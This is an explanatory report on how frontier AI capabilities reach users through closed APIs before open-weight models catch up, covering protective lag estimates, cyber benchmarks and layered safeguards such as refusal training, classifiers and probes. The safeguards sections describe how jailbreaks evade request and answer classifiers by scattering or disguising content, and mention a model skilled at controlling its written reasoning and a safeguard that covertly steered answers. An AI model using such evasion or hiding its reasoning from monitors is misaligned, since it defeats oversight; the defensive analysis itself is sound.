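# How AI capabilities spread through closed access before open weights arrive: APIs, jailbreaks and fine-tuning services

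## The lag before a capability is freely available, and where closed access fits

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, can publish a model as a file that anyone may download, or keep it on their own servers and let customers send it requests over the internet. People who worry about misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, usually consider the server safer because the company keeps control of a dangerous ability until somebody publishes a model that also has it. That delay gives people time to prepare. But the public can use a model on a server too, often from the day it launches, so the length of the delay depends partly on what those users can get the model to do.

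### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

The file holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs are right, and it is the expensive part. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of researchers. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

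A closed model's weights stay on the servers of its provider or the provider's partners. Users can only send it requests, either through a chat product or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, run and altered by anyone. People often call such models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data.

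The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes four arrangements as "closed", ranging from least to most access. In the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. In the second, people can use it only through an app, and in the third, they can use it through an API. In the fourth, the API also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. These customers can change how the model behaves without having its weights.

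Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The developer also can't monitor for misuse, because the model runs on other people's machines.

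The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights: the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A safeguard here is any measure a provider uses to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as account bans and safety classifiers (AI systems that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones). These work only while the provider controls access. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, still has an effect after the weights are published, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

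Weights can also get out without the developer's consent. No confirmed public case of theft was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But at least one model has leaked. Meta's Llama appeared online in 2023, a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

### Why a capability spreads even if nobody publishes it

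A dangerous capability would spread even if no company ever published its weights and no one ever stole them, because the cost of training a model to any given standard keeps falling. Training a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from figures like these to build a simple model of who gets a capability, and when.

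An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *H*(*i*) computing operations, where *H* stands for how much computing a dollar buys. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = *A*(*b*), where *A* stands for how well the training methods use them, which gives *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)). Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same investment gives higher performance next year than it does now.

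That change has two effects. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and his co-authors call the access effect. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect. They took both ideas from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), whose *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* applied them to training data instead of computing.

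Pilz and colleagues show how the two effects work together by following an unnamed "Capability X" through three groups of developers. The companies that spend most on computing reach it first. Firms with moderate budgets can train a model that has it some time later, and individuals can do so later still. By then, the performance effect has also improved the biggest spenders' models. So a new dangerous capability tends to appear first at a few large companies, which will usually have something better by the time it reaches everyone else and might use that better model for defence.

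According to the paper, there are limits to how far leaders can rely on better models for defence. If performance hits a ceiling, as it did years ago for reading handwritten digits, the laggards catch up and the leaders no longer have a better model to defend with. In some fields, attack may also be easier than defence. For example, even a very good protein-predicting model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a worse one.

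### Time to adapt

In the 2025 version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls it the "adaptation buffer", a name that also suggests a policy. She treats the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as a limited time in which society knows what is coming and can prepare for it.

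Toner was arguing against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely. She accepts that a policy aimed at the frontier, wherever it is at the time, can concentrate on the few developers with the largest computing clusters. But a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to reach every year, so a government that wanted to restrict it would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil. She thinks such a regime would fail and would do a lot of damage to freedom. She would rather accept that the capability will spread and use the time before it does to prepare.

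Modest delays lengthen the buffer by pushing back the date when the capability becomes widely available, and better forecasts lengthen it by letting people know earlier that they should start preparing. Toner does not promise that this will be enough. The buffer may still be too short, the preparations may be too hard, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

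Bernardi and colleagues discuss what people would do with the time. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who gets them from measures that reduce the harm once a capability has spread, and they count only the second kind as adaptation. Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can defend itself without changing the AI model. It can make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that the attempt is less likely. It can train staff to spot such emails, so that the attempt fails. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft is worth less.

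Adaptation takes time, though. Somebody has to identify the threat, choose a response, put it in place and check whether it works, and past efforts have been slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. If adaptation is anywhere near that slow, a few months more or less in the buffer matter a good deal, and so does knowing when the buffer ends.

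### Where closed access fits

In their model with three groups of developers, Pilz and colleagues explicitly assume that people can use only the capabilities of models they train themselves. An individual would therefore have to wait until training becomes cheap, when in reality they can pay for a subscription. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that APIs give people with little computing power "access to otherwise inaccessible advanced capabilities". They add that the developer keeps control of the interaction and can build in safeguards. In the 2025 version they describe such access as controlled and reversible, unlike publishing weights.

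A provider can close an account, but it can only act on misuse it has noticed, and it cannot take back answers the user has already received. A user who wants a chemical recipe or working attack software may need only one good answer.

Toner's account has a similar gap. She values the present practice in which new frontier models "are kept private" and open equivalents follow after months or years. But only the weights are private if millions of people can query the model. AISI more carefully describes the window as the time before frontier cyber capabilities may become accessible "without the same safeguards". The value of that window depends largely on whether the safeguards work. If they don't, it is less reassuring that an equally strong open-weight model is still some months away (four to seven, on AISI's cyber tests).

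The protective lag, which is the quantity that matters to defenders, is the time between the first release of a dangerous capability and the moment a given kind of misuser can realistically use it. That moment depends on how much money and effort the misuser can spend and how much risk of getting caught they can bear, so a well-funded criminal group and a lone amateur face different lags for the same capability.

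### The argument, and what would show it wrong

The case for looking beyond the secrecy of weights has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Frontier capability reaches the public at launch.
2. Safeguards are what separate those users from its dangerous part.
3. People can bypass the safeguards or train them away.
4. So the protective lag depends on the safeguards as well as on secret weights.

We can mostly tell whether frontier capability reaches the public at launch from release dates, prices, the countries where a product is sold, and whether the public gets the same model the company tested. The premise that the public gets it at launch would be false for a model a company kept for its own use, and only partly true for one it released to approved customers first. The premise could also be true of chat and coding in general but false of the one ability that matters, if the company sold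 a version without it.

The claim about safeguards is harder to pin down because it assumes both that the model has the dangerous ability and that the safeguards are what keep users from it. A developer can try to ensure that the model lacks the ability, for example by removing documents on biological weapons from the training data. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) distinguishes such measures from those that control a model which still has the ability. If the ability is truly absent, a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards) cannot give users access to it. The claim also fails if the model's help adds little to what a misuser could find in a library, or if the real obstacle is something no model supplies, such as laboratory materials. Researchers use the word "uplift" to mean how much a model helps a misuser beyond existing tools and information.

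*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what a proper test would involve. A hypothetical developer has to demonstrate that its safeguards keep risk low, so it estimates the danger under three conditions: without the model, with a version trained to answer every request, and with the public version. If the unrestricted version hardly raises the danger compared with having no model, the safeguards are preventing very little. If the unrestricted version raises the danger a lot and the public version does not, the safeguards are reducing the danger as the premise assumes.

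Almost nobody disputes that safeguards can be bypassed. Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that jailbreaks could get around many of them without access to weights. The dispute is about how much time and effort this takes. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer pays a red team to attack the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered in a given number of hours. Account bans count as extra hours. The developer then compares the resulting curve with an estimate of how long a misuser would be willing to keep trying. If the model would save an amateur three months of work, a safeguard that takes two days to defeat will not stop them, but one that takes four months effectively will, because they would do better without the model. The premise would be false, for practical purposes, if every bypass took more effort than it was worth or if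 providers closed each one before anybody could make much use of it.

Users may also try to train a model's safeguards away. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* treats changes to a model's weights as a threat exclusive to open-weight models because users of closed models cannot access the weights. This overlooks fine-tuning services, where the customer supplies the examples and the provider uses them to change the weights. How much this matters depends on which models providers offer for fine-tuning and whether their checks catch customers who upload harmful data.

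The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold for the same capability and the same person. A skilled red-teamer may defeat a safeguard in an afternoon, but the amateur who would gain most from a model's help with biology may be bad at jailbreaking. Results about the red-teamer apply to the amateur only if the methods circulate, free or for sale. Even when all three premises are true, the conclusion matters little in practice if an open-weight model of equal strength arrives before most misusers have found a way past the closed model's safeguards. In that case the publication of weights sets the lag, and better safeguards on the closed model would not have lengthened it.

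A user who jailbreaks a model is still in a weaker position than someone who has downloaded the weights, because the provider may notice and then fix the hole, close the account or, as a last resort, withdraw the model. The provider can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Keeping the weights secret therefore still gives some protection after a safeguard fails, and how much depends on how quickly the provider finds out. The hardest part to measure is how much misusers are willing to spend, which the provider's systems can't show. The scheme of Clymer and colleagues relies on a survey of experts for this, so any estimate of the protective lag will rest partly on informed guesses about misusers.

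## How quickly a new closed model reaches users, and how far open weights trail

Companies used to release language models slowly. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published the others in stages, ending with the full model that November. In June 2020 it released GPT-3 as a closed model, available only through an API. OpenAI kept a waiting list for about 17 months, and for much of that time few people could use the model. In most launches today, companies still keep the weights secret but don't use a waiting list.

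### A launch, step by step

A company releases a new closed model in its own chat product and usually opens API access the same day. Programmers who already have an API account only have to change the model's name in their code. Coding tools, in which a model reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands, tend to offer the new model within hours. Some of these tools belong to the company that made the model and others to outside firms, such as GitHub's Copilot. Large cloud companies also resell models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it was available in Anthropic's apps, its API and all three major clouds on the first day. Customers who buy through a cloud have their account with the cloud company, so that company also has a say in who gets access.

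A user's access depends on what they pay. Free users of a chat product often get a small number of messages with the best model before the product switches them to a weaker one. Subscribers get more, and API customers pay for each request, with usage limits that rise as they build a payment history.

These limits hold back some misusers far more than others. Ten messages may be enough for someone who needs one good answer, but getting a model to break into a network by itself takes much more use. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word) in each simulated attack on a company network, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at list prices. A free account doesn't allow that much use, but a criminal willing to pay could easily afford it.

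Providers also exclude some countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their products in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, although people there can try to use borrowed or resold accounts. A few models still go to approved customers first, as GPT-3 did and as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

### How many people can use a new model on the first day

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The Gemini figure isn't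 directly comparable with OpenAI's, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once, many of whom a weekly count would miss.

Figures like these count a product's users, who don't all get its newest model. GPT-5 was available to nearly all of ChatGPT's users soon after its release. OpenAI began rolling it out to free and paying users on August 7, 2025, when ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users, and to business and university customers a week later. Free users could send ten messages every five hours before a smaller model took over. GPT-5 was strongest when reasoning, or working through a problem before answering, but few free users used a reasoning model on a given day. A few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that share had risen from under 1% to 7%.

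Google made Gemini 3 Pro available to everyone in the Gemini app on its launch day in November 2025, when the app had about 650 million monthly users. In Google's search engine, only paying subscribers got it at first. User counts can also overstate access to a model's capabilities. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it later that month. While it was available, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so a user with access to Fable 5 might not get its answer to a sensitive question.

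A product's user count is an upper limit on how many people use a new ability, and the true number is probably much lower. For misuse, though, the number of users matters less than how easily someone can get access. People had to ask OpenAI for access to GPT-3 and wait, whereas they could sign up for GPT-5 the same day.

Some open-weight models are now closed when they first come out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Measurements of how far open weights trail should use the date such a model's weights are published.

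### The falling price of a fixed capability

Once a model can do something, the price of getting a model to do it drops quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test) falls about 13-fold a year. Some prices fall much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

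*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower rate, roughly 5 to 10 times a year. It also notes that earlier estimates vary widely. One of them tracked the "cost of pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer, calculated as the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set. Because the rate depends so much on the task, the average for science questions and mathematics may not hold for hacking or biology.

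Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 experiment on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its code before the update reaches users, and the researchers had GLM-5.3 turn those fixes into working attacks on people who had not yet received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the same attack would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. If the price fell fivefold a year, it would cost $200 and then $40.

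Lower prices shorten the protective lag mainly for people with little money, but they make failed attempts cheaper for everyone. An attack that works one time in fifty is a poor investment at $1,000 a try but a reasonable one at $6.

### How far open weights trail in general

The best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI's main measurement. This measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap is the time since that date. It grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops.

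The average lag depends heavily on how Epoch defined "significantly". A model's index score is uncertain, so Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous because a model can pass it while probably being the weaker of the two. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher index score, the average lag would have been six months.

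Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, shows how the strict and generous tests differ. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 18, 2025 (153.5), so on the strict test it was at least five months behind when it came out. But its plausible scores ranged from about 148 to 159, so it could match a later model on the generous test.

Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The leading closed companies also don't always release their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than it appears. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the first reason. It put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on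 private ones. If private benchmarks better predict how a model does on unfamiliar work, which seems likely, defenders may have several months more than the usual headline figure suggests.

The most recent general figures, from December 3, 2026, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counted the days that open-weight models took to reach scores closed models had set earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The shorter figure is the relevant one for the public as a whole, since the public's gap depends on the best open-weight model.

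The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) used outside data and found that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the performance gap briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. Epoch's average gap for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, slightly shorter than its figure for 2026.

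The same gap in months means a larger gap in ability when the frontier moves faster. Epoch's four-month gap in early 2026 corresponded to eight points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A gap in ability can also look small in everyday use. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, had 1,424. By the standard formula for chess ratings, a 79-point lead means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. The two models are close to interchangeable for everyday questions, but that is little evidence that they are equally good at breaking into a network.

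### How far they trail on hacking

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, revising its earlier figure of 6 to 10 months. The new estimate covers only cyber tasks and draws on two kinds of test. The earlier figure came from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

One test used 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

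The other kind of test was the "cyber range", a simulated network that a model has to attack without human help. The best known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and because a stall may reflect poor long-term planning as much as poor hacking. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

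The open-weight models were also cheaper. The 100-million-token run that cost $85 with Opus 4.6 would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices. The DeepSeek model was weaker, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus run.

Other testers have reached similar figures, but they differ on whether open-weight models lag more on hacking than in general. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the US government, also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, but found its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag on hacking shorter than the general one. Epoch's results suggest the opposite. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on hacking, while Epoch's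 average for general ability is a four-month lag. Some of this difference may be due to method, since Epoch's general figure rises to six months on its strict test. The evidence so far is too mixed to say that open-weight models are either especially good or especially bad at hacking for their age.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in what models can finish. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Another test used 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best closed models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20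 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

The closed models in that comparison ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful, even though it is weaker.

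AISI had rarely seen hacking ability rise as sharply as it did with two closed models from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. It warned in July that its figures for the gap could not predict whether open-weight models would improve as suddenly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a first answer. On three new ranges with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026. Moonshot released the hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, and the weights in November, five months after. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. It adds that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, and neither model completed the hardest range.

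### Models that run on one graphics card

A person who downloads a model still needs a machine to run it on. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured the lag for models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It first worked out how large such a model can be:

memory needed = weights + working memory for the text so far + about 2 GiB of overhead

Epoch assumed that users compress the weights to about half a byte each, which makes the model much smaller but slightly worse. It also assumed that the text is about 8,000 tokens long, which takes up 6.6 GiB. The RTX 5090 has just under 30 GiB of memory, enough for a model with about 40 billion weights.

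Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best scores of models below the size limit and another to the best scores of any model, and measured the average gap between them in months. The small models trailed by about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six months on a combined index and twelve months on the Arena leaderboard. They were catching up on Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

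The real lag is probably somewhat longer because, as Epoch notes, developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Newer reasoning models also write a lot before they answer, which takes up memory. At 20,000 tokens, the working memory grows to about 15 GiB, and by the same formula the largest model that fits shrinks to around 25 billion weights.

The open-weight models closest to the frontier are far too big to run on one of these cards. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, had about a trillion weights, which would fill roughly 17 of the cards before counting working memory. An amateur who wants to run everything at home, where no company can see the requests, therefore waits longer than the reported four or five months for open models to catch up. Somebody willing to rent a server can avoid the extra wait and still run a copy whose safeguards they have removed.

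## The safeguards between a user and a dangerous capability

Claude Fable 5 is capable of turning a known flaw in a web browser into a working attack. Anthropic gives a few approved partners the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos 5 produced a full working attack in 221 of 250 attempts, in tests on flaws in an older version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual defences. To get the same help from Fable 5, somebody with an ordinary account would have to get past the model's training to refuse and the automated checks that run while it works. If the checks flag the request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic has a record to review later whether or not the checks flag the request.

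### Refusal training

Anthropic trains its models to decline harmful requests, and this works well when people ask plainly. With no other safeguards in place, it tested Mythos 5 on harmful requests in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy. The model avoided helping with the harm about 97% of the time, and it refused only 0.03% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the user had already assembled through the earlier ones.

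Refusal training does much worse against jailbreaks. For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks, and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no other safeguard in place. The model blocked only 14%. The model was older and the prompts were different, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 97%. But a high refusal rate on plain requests is clearly a poor guide to how a model will handle someone who has copied a jailbreak.

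### Classifiers on the request and the answer

Anthropic added safety classifiers to catch what refusal training misses. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what they should block, such as recipes for mustard gas. They use Claude to write many requests and answers that the rules allow or forbid, then translate some and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks. They train the classifiers on these examples and on a set of harmless requests that a contractor supplied to reduce wrong blocks. When a new threat appears, the researchers can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

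The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it, so the system could stop an answer partway through. Together they cut the success rate of the 10,000 jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had held up well against human testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to be practical.

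*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers exploited safeguards that check the request and the answer separately. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so that the first classifier did not flag it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so that the second classifier did not flag that.

These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of hard science questions, but it scored 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers worried about the difference between the two attacks' scores because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

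Cunningham and colleagues replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. A disguised answer is easier to recognise when it is read alongside the instructions for disguising it. The exchange classifier alone worked better than the old pair of request and answer classifiers, but it cost about 50% more to run.

### Using the model's internal signals

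The researchers then brought the cost down by checking in two stages. A cheap check screens everything and passes anything suspicious to an expensive one, which gives this cost per exchange:

cost = cheap check + (share passed on × expensive check)

The first attempt screened every exchange with a small classifier, which cost a third as much to run as the main one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. The total was therefore 1/3 + 0.10, or about 43% of the cost of running the main classifier on everything, and most of that went on the small classifier.

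The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. A language model computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it processes. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. With 5.5% of exchanges passed on to the main classifier, the total computation falls to about 5.5% of what running that classifier on everything would take, an eighth of the earlier two-stage figure.

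Training the probe was harder, because a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the passages where the probe's score for harm was highest. Labelling every word of a harmful exchange as harmful would have taught the probe to flag ordinary openings. The researchers also averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not trigger a block. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score gives the probe's score a weight of 55% and the classifier's 45%. The combination performs better than either one alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

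In December 2025 the researchers ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, so the second stage cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe had flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. That comparison overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the new system's rate is only about a third lower than that. The reduction in computation is much larger, since the new system needs only 3.5% of the extra computation that their version of the older design did. Human testers also found serious vulnerabilities in it less often.

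OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage checks for a topic, such as biology, rather than for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter is harder to evade with an innocent-sounding purpose, but it sends more ordinary requests to the second stage.

A monitor can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works only if the written reasoning shows what the model is doing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

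### The switch to a weaker model

Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow the same design, with a probe on all traffic and a classifier behind it. Anthropic trained them mainly on long autonomous tasks, because it thinks those make widespread abuse possible. In a test where nobody tried to hide what they were doing, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to get the model to build attacks on Google's Chrome browser. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model may have done some useful work by then.

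When the system flags a request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and tell the user. This is less annoying than a refusal because a user whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer. The switch removes most of the ability to build attacks but much less of the ability to find flaws. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced a full working attack in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. When the task was to find a flaw in other software without hints, Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5% of the programs and Mythos 5 crashed 80%. Opus 4.8 also has some cyber safeguards of its own.

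This affects when the protective lag starts. If the classifiers hold, the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave the public Opus 4.8's ability to write attacks, which it already had, rather than Mythos 5's.

Fable 5 also has classifiers for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy its abilities into other models, and for work on building frontier AI. At first, the safeguard against frontier AI work could alter a user's query or steer the model's answer without the user's knowledge. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within 48 hours after a strong public reaction, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Honest users need to know when they are getting a weaker answer, but a notice also shows attackers which attempts failed, which makes it easier to improve the next one.

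The last layer works after the model has answered. Anthropic analyses stored traffic for patterns of misuse, which can reveal an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests.

### What Fable 5 blocks, and the safety margin

Anthropic divides cyber requests to Fable 5 into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block all of it |
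| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security, writing attack code, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, taking malware apart to study it, analysing logs | Allow it, so any block is probably a mistake |

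"Dual-use" help is useful to both attackers and defenders. Even some prohibited techniques have defensive uses, but Anthropic blocks them because attackers gain far more from them. The high-risk class is more difficult because a company may hire someone to break into its network and report the weak points, and that person might type exactly the same request as a criminal. The only difference is that the company has given permission, which the classifier can't verify.

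Whether a dual-use request counts as high-risk or low-risk also depends on what other companies' models can do. Finding a flaw is high-risk if no other widely available model could find it, and low-risk once several can. As open-weight models improve, Anthropic therefore has less reason to block the same request.

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row the safety margin. A classifier scores each exchange, and the provider chooses the score at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model to be able to offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

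The margin between the threshold and the prohibited class also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the threshold gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway, and an attacker needs a stronger one to reach the prohibited class.

Blocking a known bypass can add to a safeguard's false positives. During the dispute over Fable 5 that June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

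### Why rare misuse means many wrong blocks

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider receives 100 million requests a day, and one in a million is harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones.

- Harmful requests: 100,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100
- Caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Missed: 1
- Wrongly blocked: 99,999,900 × 0.005 = about 500,000

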